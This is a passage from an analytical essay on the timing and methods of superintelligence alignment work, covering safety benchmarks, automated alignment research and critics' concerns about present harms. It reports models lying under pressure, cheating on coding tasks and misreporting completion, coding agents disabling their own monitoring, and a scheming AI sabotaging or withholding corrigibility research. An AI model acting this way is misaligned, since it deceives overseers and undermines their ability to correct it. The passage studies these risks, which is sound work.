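| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
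| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 29% |
| Resisting tricks that people have written to get harmful answers | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

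The ability tests agreed with one another at 67.5% on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA behaved much like additional ability tests. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study behaved this way. Ren and colleagues call presenting gains on such benchmarks as progress on safety "safetywashing".

How a score is calculated can matter as much as what it measures. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always gives 90% as its confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always gives 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, because their stated confidence matches their accuracy. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second, because it also rewards being right. The Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a measure of calibration error alone, on which these two models would tie, correlated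 at only 20%.

A correlation across models doesn't prove that capability caused the improvement, since companies may also give their best models more safety training. Ren and colleagues partly address this with results from base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots. Among these models, TruthfulQA scores still correlated with capability at about 70%.

The weapons result is negative by design. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 could help someone design a weapon. The sycophancy result is more interesting, because nothing in the design of that test forces capable models to do badly.

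A later benchmark gave a similar result for honesty. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave each model tasks that put it under pressure to state something false, for example about the American poverty rate in 2020. They then asked about the same fact without pressure, took those answers as the model's belief, and counted a lie when its statement under pressure contradicted them. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87%) but less honest (−60%). Lying rates among ten well-known models ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models became somewhat more honest when researchers applied simple interventions aimed at honesty.

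These correlations are rougher than they look. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined a test in which models read records of AI agents' work and decide whether the behaviour was unsafe. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam, correlated at 71% with accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records, but at only 16% with the share of safe records that the model correctly passed. The second correlation had been 85% when the team had tested only nine models. On the test's official score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

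The broad pattern is still plausible. More capable models have more knowledge, so they do better on problems that require it, but greater capability has often failed to make models act on that knowledge. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on the problems that will persist and leave those that scaling will fix.

Although that sounds like an argument for specialists, in the same paper Ren and colleagues call alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research. They list plausible verbal arguments for and against working on each topic, and find that such arguments poorly predict which benchmarks track capability. They make an exception for speculation that identifies possible failures, and give corrigibility as an example.

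They also dismiss two benchmarks for scalable oversight, the study of how weaker judges can supervise stronger systems, because scores on them correlate with capability at 78% and 89%. But these benchmarks, an exam in graduate-level science and a test of reading long passages, measure whether a model can answer hard questions. They don't measure whether a weaker judge would notice if the model lied about the answers, so these correlations have little bearing on whether oversight improves by itself.

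### Fixing what people can see

Commercial safety work may also use up the time available for everything else. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, makes this argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough to hold a system back until it is solved, and illegible if it is so obscure that they are likely to release the system anyway.

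Suppose the hidden problem will take five years to solve and the visible one six, and a company will release its system as soon as it has solved the visible one. The hidden problem is then solved a year before the release. But if extra researchers join the work on the visible problem and finish it in four years, the company releases its system a year before anyone has solved the hidden problem.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value, and that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists examples, including the concentration of power after AGI and the need for AI to be competent at philosophy before anyone relies on it for safety research. Dai feels "some hopelessness" about getting all of them understood.

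Several readers doubted that leaders would hold back a release at all. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders ignore even visible problems, solving one makes the world better off without bringing the release forward. But then showing leaders the hidden problems would do little good either.

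The argument can hold even without cautious leaders, because customers have no use for a badly aligned system, so companies have no reason to release it. But a somewhat better aligned system can do valuable work, which gives companies a huge incentive to release it even though nobody understands it or can fully trust it. Krueger calls this the "ditch of danger". The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers helped to develop and which made chatbots helpful enough to sell to the public.

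Dai reports a different objection from Paul Christiano, who led some of that research. People may have to learn to align current models before they can align much stronger ones, so work on the visible problem may speed up work on the hidden one. The strength of this objection depends on how well the methods carry over to stronger systems.

Dai's argument also applies to specialists. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), Critch warns that whether any technical field is helpful, including alignment, depends on how people apply it. A partial solution to superintelligence alignment could persuade a company to build something it would otherwise have been afraid to build. Still, most safety work in companies will go to the faults that customers and regulators complain about. If a superintelligence can fail in a way that no test reveals, that failure is extremely illegible.

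### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars was in effect an argument for starting later. Nobody has landed on Mars yet, and overpopulation there would take generations to develop. The settlers would notice it long before it became dangerous, and they would know much more than we do about how to deal with it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that people are already investing enormous sums in making AI more capable. He compared this to planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what everyone would breathe, drink or eat on arrival. He added that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would call it too soon to start work.

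Overcrowding on Mars would give people time to respond, while a lack of air would kill them on the first day. So Ng and Russell disagree partly about whether people would get useful warning of a misaligned superintelligence. Russell's reply shows that somebody must solve the problem before the system arrives, but not that they had to start in 2015. The planners of a Mars mission might sensibly put off designing the air supply until they knew the size of the ship, as long as that left them enough time.

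### Two claimed precedents

Muehlhauser defended MIRI's early start by comparing it to two fields in which theory came long before practice.

One example is Butler Lampson's work on covert channels. In 1973 Lampson considered how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. Even a program that can't send messages can leak data by speeding up or slowing down its use of the computer, because another program can read the changes as a code. Lampson described this channel and proposed rules for closing it. By the 1980s, the US Defense Department required the makers of its most secure systems to search for such leaks.

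This shows that a theorist can describe a real danger decades before anyone suffers from it. But Lampson was studying computers that existed, and anyone who doubted the leak could build one and measure it. Describing the danger also didn't remove it. In January 2018, more than four decades after Lampson explained the principle, researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that read secrets by timing a processor's memory. They affected most computers then in use.

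Quantum computing is a better precedent, since the machines didn't exist yet. In 1994 Peter Shor published a method for quickly factoring large numbers on a quantum computer, which could break much of the encryption in common use. Nobody ran a quantum algorithm on even two quantum bits until 1998.

His warning gave cryptographers time to prepare. The US standards agency, NIST, asked for replacement methods in December 2016 and published its first standards in August 2024. This process was hard to speed up, because confidence in a cipher grows as many people try and fail to break it. One candidate survived more than four years of public scrutiny before two mathematicians broke it in about an hour on a single processor core.

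Shor, however, had an exact description of a machine that nobody had built. Physicists had worked out the laws of quantum mechanics in the 1920s, so he could prove what any such computer would do. Nobody has comparable laws for a superintelligence, and MIRI's theorists had to guess which simplified agents would resemble it. The quantum case supports early theory much more strongly when theorists already know the rules that will govern the future machine than when they must first discover them.

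### When to do which work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considers why an hour of work can be worth more in one decade than in another.

The main reason to wait is that it is hard to predict which work will matter. A researcher who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe may learn that another kind matters more, that better tools have made the work easy, or that industry would have done it anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. MIRI's experience is consistent with this concern, because MIRI planned its theoretical research before anyone knew that the leading systems would be large neural networks.

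Some work is more valuable if people do it early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it early wastes less work. Training is useful for the rest of a career. An hour spent recruiting people to the field might produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord therefore recommended more work of these kinds over the next decade, and more direct research on particular risks after that.

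He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. Forecasters now expect it much sooner, and the decade he discussed has ended, so the same reasoning now favours direct research.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, added that nobody knows the deadline. If AI comes late, many people will have had time to work on its safety. If it comes early, only the people already working can help. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compares the value v of a little extra work on AI that arrives soon, S (within 20 years), and later, L (20 to 70 years away):

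v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the chance of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be in that case, and r is the total work the problem will receive before its deadline. The last ratio assumes that every doubling of the total adds the same amount to the chance of success. One more year of work is then worth ten times as much on a problem that will receive 100 years as on one that will receive 1,000.

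Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues for estimates. Multiplying the median ratios gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3, so work aimed at early AI came out roughly three times as valuable as work on later AI, although early AI seemed much less likely. In a second model, work today attracts more work in future, and a single ratio comparing how much work each problem had already received replaces the last two ratios. The result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which slightly favours work on later AI.

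The estimates varied so much that neither result is reliable. In the first model, the lowest figures combine to give about 0.12 and the highest give 153. But one input has clearly changed since 2015. If we now think early AI is four times as likely as later AI, and keep the other medians the same, the models give 60 and 12, and both results favour preparing for early arrival. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* uses a later model and concludes that funders should probably be spending more now.

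### Eight years of steps

Cotton-Barratt's models add up the work done, so eighty people working for one year count the same as ten people working for eight years. That is wrong if the steps have to be done in order, like building the floors of a skyscraper.

Suppose a solution requires eight years of such steps and the system arrives at the end of year ten. Ten people who start now would finish two years before it arrives, after 80 person-years of work. A thousand people who start at the end of year seven would put in 3,000 person-years by the time it arrives but still have five years of steps left.

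With these numbers, an early start changes the outcome only if the system arrives between year eight and year fifteen, because the group that starts early finishes in year eight and the group that starts late finishes in year fifteen.

Much depends on the assumption that the serial steps take eight years, and nobody knows the true figure. Ord was less certain about serial work than about anything else in his essay, and noted that examples from business suggested a couple of years at most. If the steps take two years, the thousand latecomers finish in year nine.

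The history of the shutdown problem doesn't settle whether alignment would be solved in time without specialists. Soares and colleagues published their theorems in 2015, Thornley proposed a way round one of their assumptions years later, and the experiments on language models came in 2026. Those three steps took eleven years, but hardly anyone was working on the problem, and a thousand people might have spotted the assumption within a month.

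Now suppose the system arrives at the end of year three. The ten people have completed three of the eight years of steps, and the thousand haven't begun. In that case, the need for serial work is no longer a reason to start slow theory, because it will be late whoever does it. The researchers would do better to look for work they can finish in three years, or to help delay the system. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to know the date precisely, and that people should plan for a range of dates. A field that does so would still keep some people on slow work, though fewer than when it seemed absurd that the system could arrive within three years.

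AI could let the slow work finish in time by shortening the steps. To fit eight years of work into three, every step would have to go about 2.7 times as fast from the beginning. If the help comes only at the start of the third year, the ten people will have six years of steps left and one year to do them, so each step will have to go six times as fast. A team that waited until then to start would need each step to go eight times as fast, so an early start still helps, but not by much.

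AI will shorten some steps more than others. It may need only an afternoon to find a proof that would have taken a mathematician a year. It may do much less to shorten a long training run, or the years other people spend trying and failing to break a method.

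## Can the problem be left to AI researchers?

People could build AI researchers to solve superintelligence alignment for them, an approach known as automated alignment research. Human specialists would then only need to align the first of these AI researchers, which is a much smaller job.

### One generation at a time

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, describe the plan in detail, though as critics of it. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Their version runs roughly as follows:

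1. People build an AI system that can do useful alignment research, and satisfy themselves that it isn't scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of its own.
2. They run many copies of it on the problem of aligning the next, more capable system.
3. People check the results and combine them into an estimate of the chance that the next system is scheming.
4. If that chance is low enough, they release the next system, and it joins the research on the one after.

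Each AI system only has to help align a slightly more capable one. As the systems improve, they take over more of the research, until the human researchers resemble funders reading reports from the teams they support.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful. His goal is an AI that safely does every kind of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who thinks people could align a superintelligence unaided should think they could build this AI too. Automating alignment research may also be the only way to finish it in time. If AI speeds up capabilities research while safety still depends on a small number of slow humans, safety research will probably fall behind.

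Carlsmith also thinks somebody will probably have an AI capable of first-rate alignment research before anyone loses control of AI. An AI capable of escaping human control would probably be able to do this research, because it would eventually have to align the successors it built for itself. The difficulty is getting it to do the work honestly and well.

The plan also has to work many times in a row. If each assessment independently has a 95% chance of being right, ten in a row will all be right only about 60% of the time. With a 99% chance each, that rises to about 90%. An early mistake is especially harmful because the flawed system then helps to judge its successors.

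### OpenAI's first attempt

OpenAI adopted a version of this plan in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company admitted that it had no way to control a superintelligence and gave a new team four years to solve the core technical problems. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on vast amounts of computing power.

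They planned to train it with AI assistants that would help people grade work too difficult to grade alone, and to study how that training carried over to tasks nobody could grade. They would then search the model automatically for bad behaviour and for problems in its internal workings. Finally, they would test their methods by deliberately training some misaligned models and checking whether the methods detected them.

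OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date on the problem over the four years. In an investigation for Fortune, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that the team never received close to this amount. His half-dozen anonymous sources told him that managers repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. One said nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

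Even on a generous reading, OpenAI promised only a fifth of the computing power it had in 2023. If its computing power doubled every year, that amount would be a tenth of the total after one year and a fortieth after three.

Sutskever left in May 2024. Leike resigned two days later, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. The team had run the weak-to-strong experiments, but according to one of Kahn's sources, a lack of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

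The team lasted ten months of a planned four years, so its end is weak evidence about whether the plan is technically sound. But it shows that the plan can fail for lack of resources. AI researchers run on the same chips that a company needs for its products, and a copy studying alignment isn't improving the next model. Carlsmith counts shortages of time, staff, money and computing power among the most serious ways to fail, and admits he has no clever answer to them. Whether a company with a technical lead would use that lead to work on alignment is partly a political question.

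### How much research AI does now

OpenAI has since returned to the idea as part of a wider effort to automate its own research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and hopes such a system could also do alignment research.

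Newer figures followed in November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises them. They estimate how often agents finished research tasks without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded 79% of the time when they watched training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better agents may not account for the whole increase.

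A research project consists of many such tasks. An agent with a 46% chance of succeeding at each task would complete a project of five in a row unaided about 2% of the time. Agents can try again when they notice a failure, but a wrong conclusion is much harder to notice than a crashed program. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

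These figures will probably go out of date quickly. In November, the evaluation group METR concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

AI agents already do some alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues describe agents that monitor other models, build test environments for them, and try to raise scores on alignment measures. They cite 2026 work by Wen and colleagues in which agents worked to improve a measure people had chosen. One such measure is the share of the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong training. An agent can pursue a target like this for weeks without anyone having to decide whether it is the right one.

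So far, automation has not led OpenAI to put fewer people on safety. EconoTimes reports that staff contributions to safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute rise of any research area OpenAI tracked. The company attributed the rise to new hires, transfers from other teams and the aftermath of a security incident in July.

OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes the industry will slow down and wants mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

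### Can an untrusted system design its own correction?

Soares and Fallenstein anticipated much of this plan in MIRI's 2014 agenda, but objected to delegating the research that would make the AI researchers trustworthy in the first place. Spelled out, their objection goes like this:

1. Almost any agent has a reason to preserve its goals, because it is less likely to achieve them if someone changes them.
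2. Successful research on corrigibility would let people change an AI's goals.
3. An AI with the wrong goals therefore has a reason to do this research badly, or to offer a method that it knows how to get around.
4. People who don't understand the problem may not notice.
5. So people need to understand corrigibility fairly well themselves before they can safely ask an AI to work on it.

The agenda also gives a mathematical reason for caution about chains of trust. An agent that accepts only formal proofs cannot show that its smarter successor's reasoning is sound by arguing that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor reasons in the same way. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out, because no consistent formal system of any real strength can prove its own consistency. The agent could still vouch for a successor that used a weaker system, but then each generation would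 be able to prove less than the one before.

Soares and Fallenstein mention partial solutions to this. It is also less of an obstacle than it sounds, because nobody expects one AI system to prove that the next is safe. The system would run experiments and estimate probabilities, as human scientists do. The theorem shows only that an agent cannot become certain about its successor just by trusting its own reasoning.

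The five-step argument is more serious, but it applies mainly to an AI that already has the wrong goals and can hide them. Carlsmith thinks the first AI researchers might not scheme, or people might detect and prevent scheming. If neither happens, people could still try to get good research out of a schemer, an approach he calls "quite scary". A schemer could sabotage its work, though a reviewer may find the flaws. It could also keep its best ideas to itself, and a reviewer would have little chance of noticing that.

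Recent incidents suggest that step 3 could come true without any scheming, because an agent that is only trying to finish its task can still damage the tools people use to correct it. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour (EconoTimes). *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the agents had treated routine instructions as permission. OpenAI thought the agents might merely have been too persistent, but had no satisfying explanation.

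Step 4 is the weakest, because people can safely use research from an AI with bad goals if they can check it without trusting or fully understanding the AI. So the case for delegation depends on which kinds of alignment research people can check.

### Judging the work and judging the worker

Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone can try to follow its arguments, or can find out who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it. Most real judgements combine the two. A detective may believe a suspect's long and consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one. The same alibi would be very weak evidence coming from a superintelligence, which could easily make it up.

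People can judge the work better with help from AI, for example by having models debate each other or having a team of models divide a long argument into parts and check each one. To judge the worker, researchers can study how its good behaviour carries over from easier tasks to harder ones. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. They can train a model on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result to estimate how far to trust it on level 3. This fails if the model is deliberately misleading them, so Carlsmith puts particular weight on tools that reveal what a model is trying to do.

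Some kinds of research are harder to check than others. When research aims to improve a number, such as a model's error rate, anyone can see whether the number improved. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, which includes biology and mathematics, people run experiments or check proofs, and experts usually come to agree. In conceptual research, no experiment or proof can settle the question by the time people need an answer, so they can only think and argue. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy and long-range forecasting, and people have a poor record of reaching agreement in both.

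A lot of alignment research is normal science. For example, researchers can train a model to have a hidden objective and test which methods find it, and these experiments run at the speed of a computer. But some of the research is conceptual, including attempts to define agency, identify new dangers and judge whether the evidence as a whole shows that a system is safe. Carlsmith puts logical induction and ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge in this group.

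Carlsmith's answer is to automate the experimental work first and use it to improve checking methods. AI researchers could, for example, keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach those results. They could also insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure whether people using AI find them. Thousands of such experiments might show which methods work well enough for conceptual research. He thinks this gives people "a real shot".

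A reader's comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests that capability research may be easier to automate than alignment research. Companies can ultimately measure capability objectively by revenue, while people can judge alignment only by their own faulty standards. A company can also recover from a failed training run. If the reader is right, extra effort on automating alignment research could narrow the gap in speed but might never close it. Carlsmith accepts that a mistake about safety may leave no second chance, but argues that industry also needs AI to do well on work that is hard to grade, and so will pay for much of the research on grading it.

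### Honest mistakes

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan can go catastrophically wrong even if none of the AI researchers is scheming. People train them partly by rewarding work that human reviewers approve of. This removes the errors that reviewers can spot, but where reviewers are poor judges of the work, it leaves the errors they miss.

AI researchers may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested. Current models also make cruder errors. According to the companies' own reports, cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished such tasks 29% of the time.

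Their most interesting argument is about combining results that are individually sound. Imagine ten papers that each report a test of whether the next system is scheming, and suppose an honest system always passes while a schemer passes each test half the time. Someone who initially puts the chance of scheming at 50% and then sees the system pass all ten tests should lower it to about 0.1%, provided the tests are independent.

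Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems work. The theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, a schemer passes every test. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and a hundred more papers based on the same theory would barely change it. Copies of one model, trained on the same data, are especially likely to share an assumption like this, and they can produce a hundred papers very quickly.

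In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity persuaded them otherwise. That mistake harmed nobody, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a misaligned system before anyone had time to correct the error.

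Bowkis and colleagues go further and argue that these errors will be harder to catch in AI research than in human research. This is plausible, but they support it with reasoning and examples rather than measurements. AI could also make some errors easier to catch, since a company could use it to repeat every experiment several times, which human scientists rarely do. Bowkis and colleagues propose a good test, in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

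### What a proof checker can't decide

Mathematics is where people can most safely accept work from an AI they don't trust. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s that is an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem. The result concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. If the rows are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are quick methods for calculating the determinant of a large table, but the theorem shows that no method can calculate the permanent using only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications.

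The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Earlier that month, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run, and Lean certified that proof too.

People can trust a proof that Lean has checked without knowing the goals of the AI that wrote it, because even a malicious AI could not get a false step past Lean unless it found a bug in it. They only have to check that the statement Lean verified is the one they meant, which is fairly easy when mathematicians agreed on the wording long ago. The non-delegation argument therefore fails for precisely stated theorems, including theorems about alignment.

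But a correct theorem about alignment can still describe an unsafe system. The compensated agent that Soares and colleagues studied provably shuts down on request, but it lets its shutdown button decay. Nayebi's multi-round guarantee covers only agents that barely plan ahead. Lean would verify either theorem without flagging that it falls short of what people want.

Thornley's work on the shutdown problem began by questioning an assumption behind the theorems. An AI system asked to prove more theorems under that assumption might have produced hundreds without questioning it. In Soares's terms, AI has become extremely good at problems that people can already state, but people cannot yet state the hardest problems in alignment. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a similar gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks in AI's abilities generally.

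AI can also help state the problem. Given a definition of a safe agent, it could search for an agent that meets the definition but still does harm, and Lean could check the example. This might have exposed the decaying button within hours, but someone would first have had to tell the system that letting the button decay counts as harm. An AI could suggest that too, and Carlsmith already considered the leading models of 2025 better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. People would still have to decide whether to accept its suggestions, and they find conceptual judgements of this kind the hardest to check.

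Automating parts of research probably raises the value of people who are good at stating the right problem. Suppose a theorist needs a month to define a safety property and eleven months to work out its consequences. If AI can work out the consequences in a day, the theorist can try nearly twelve definitions a year instead of one. Someone whose main skill is proving theorems that others have stated loses much of their advantage.

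How much the value rises depends on whether alignment needs new concepts soon. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build the first trustworthy AI researchers mostly through experiments like those they already run. If so, experimenters matter most for now, and theorists will matter more once AI produces alignment theory in bulk that somebody has to judge.

Before AI can take over alignment research, developers may need human specialists to teach it. Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work for an AI to learn from and few experts who can grade its attempts. Those experts also disagree about which existing research is good, so a company that trained an AI researcher on their approval would have to choose which experts to use.

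## Does this work take attention and resources from present harms?

Biased software can already affect whether someone gets a job, a loan or a longer prison sentence. Many AI ethics researchers, who study such harms, think that talk of superintelligence draws attention and money away from present harms. If they are right, work on superintelligence alignment makes it harder to help people whom AI is harming now, a drawback that alignment specialists rarely take into account.

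### The critics' case

The European non-profit AlgorithmWatch investigates how automated systems affect people. Its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) takes long-term risks seriously, but complains that superintelligence gets "outsized attention" when highly capable models already need governing.

Loi and colleagues think the usual argument for working on superintelligence has several flaws. It assumes superintelligence is inevitable, so people debate how to align it instead of whether they want it and who should decide. It also multiplies a small chance of extinction by a vast number of future lives, and the result outweighs any wrong that people suffer today. They think the argument also suits AI companies, whose profits are safe if AI stays under control and will hardly matter if it doesn't. They accept that near-term and long-term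 work could inform each other, but they see no prospect of real dialogue while one side's calculations always put its own problem first.

Other critics focus more on who benefits. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that technology executives warn of catastrophe while racing to build the systems they warn about, because the warning makes them seem indispensable. He writes that people debating whether a future AI might eliminate humanity are not discussing the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, used the promise of advanced AI to dismiss AI's present harm to the climate. Schmidt said that people are not set up to coordinate on climate change, so the best hope is to build more data centres and let advanced AI solve it.

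Even some writers who want the two sides to cooperate accept much of this. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) say that talk of extinction makes companies' products look powerful, attracts staff and investors, and lets executives appear to welcome regulation while they avoid questions about copyright and surveillance.

All this is a good reason to be suspicious when a company issues such a warning, but it doesn't show that the warning is false. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Talk of the risk may also benefit AI companies more than it benefits the research. OpenAI, for example, reportedly never came close to giving its superalignment team the computing power it had promised.

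Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a different objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone reforms them. They therefore want a broad range of defences against AI's risks, "of which alignment is only one part". They think the most neglected defence is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They are just as dissatisfied with people who only want to protect existing institutions from disruption.

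How much slow adoption by institutions weakens the case for specialists depends on where a misaligned system would cause harm. If a hospital or court has to adopt the system before it can cause harm, slow adoption delays the harm as well as the benefits. It offers less protection against a system that misbehaves inside the company that built it, because nobody else has to adopt it first.

Critics who say this work harms people today make three claims: it diverts attention from present harms, it diverts money and talent, and the long-run problem is too speculative to deserve any of these. Each claim needs separate evidence.

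### Attention

The best evidence on attention comes from three experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 10,800 people online in the first half of 2024. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

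Each participant read either no headlines or five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

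The existential headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risks, raising their rating of AI's capability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the group that read nothing.

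| Rating of present harms | Scale | First measurement | Repeated in the third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the critics, and it did not recur in the larger third study. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of them were true, about three would pass the usual 5% test by luck, so the researchers adjusted their results for the number of tests. After adjustment, the fall just missed the 5% threshold. The rise of 0.18 passed easily, but the repeat did not.

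Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. So the fear that a few alarming articles will make the public forget about bias looks exaggerated.

The experiments are much less informative about the diversion that critics mostly have in mind, such as when a newspaper runs a story about extinction and may drop one about hiring software as a result. Participants who read about extinction were compared with people who read nothing, so the extinction story didn't replace one about bias. Participants also didn't have to choose between risks in the ratings, since they could give every risk a ten. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank outcomes, but their main test of distraction uses the separate ratings. The participants were also members of the public, who don't choose a newspaper's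 front page or set a regulator's priorities.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, reaches a similar conclusion. It counts the experiments as evidence that individuals are not distracted from present harms, but leaves open the effect on institutions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

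Krakovna (2018), an alignment researcher, wrote in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* that most articles on advanced AI were alarmist and ignored the real arguments. She said she would be "very happy" if the media stopped writing about superintelligence and covered the safety and ethics of current systems instead. If she was right, specialists in the long-run problem could give up this media coverage with little harm to their research.

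### Money and talent

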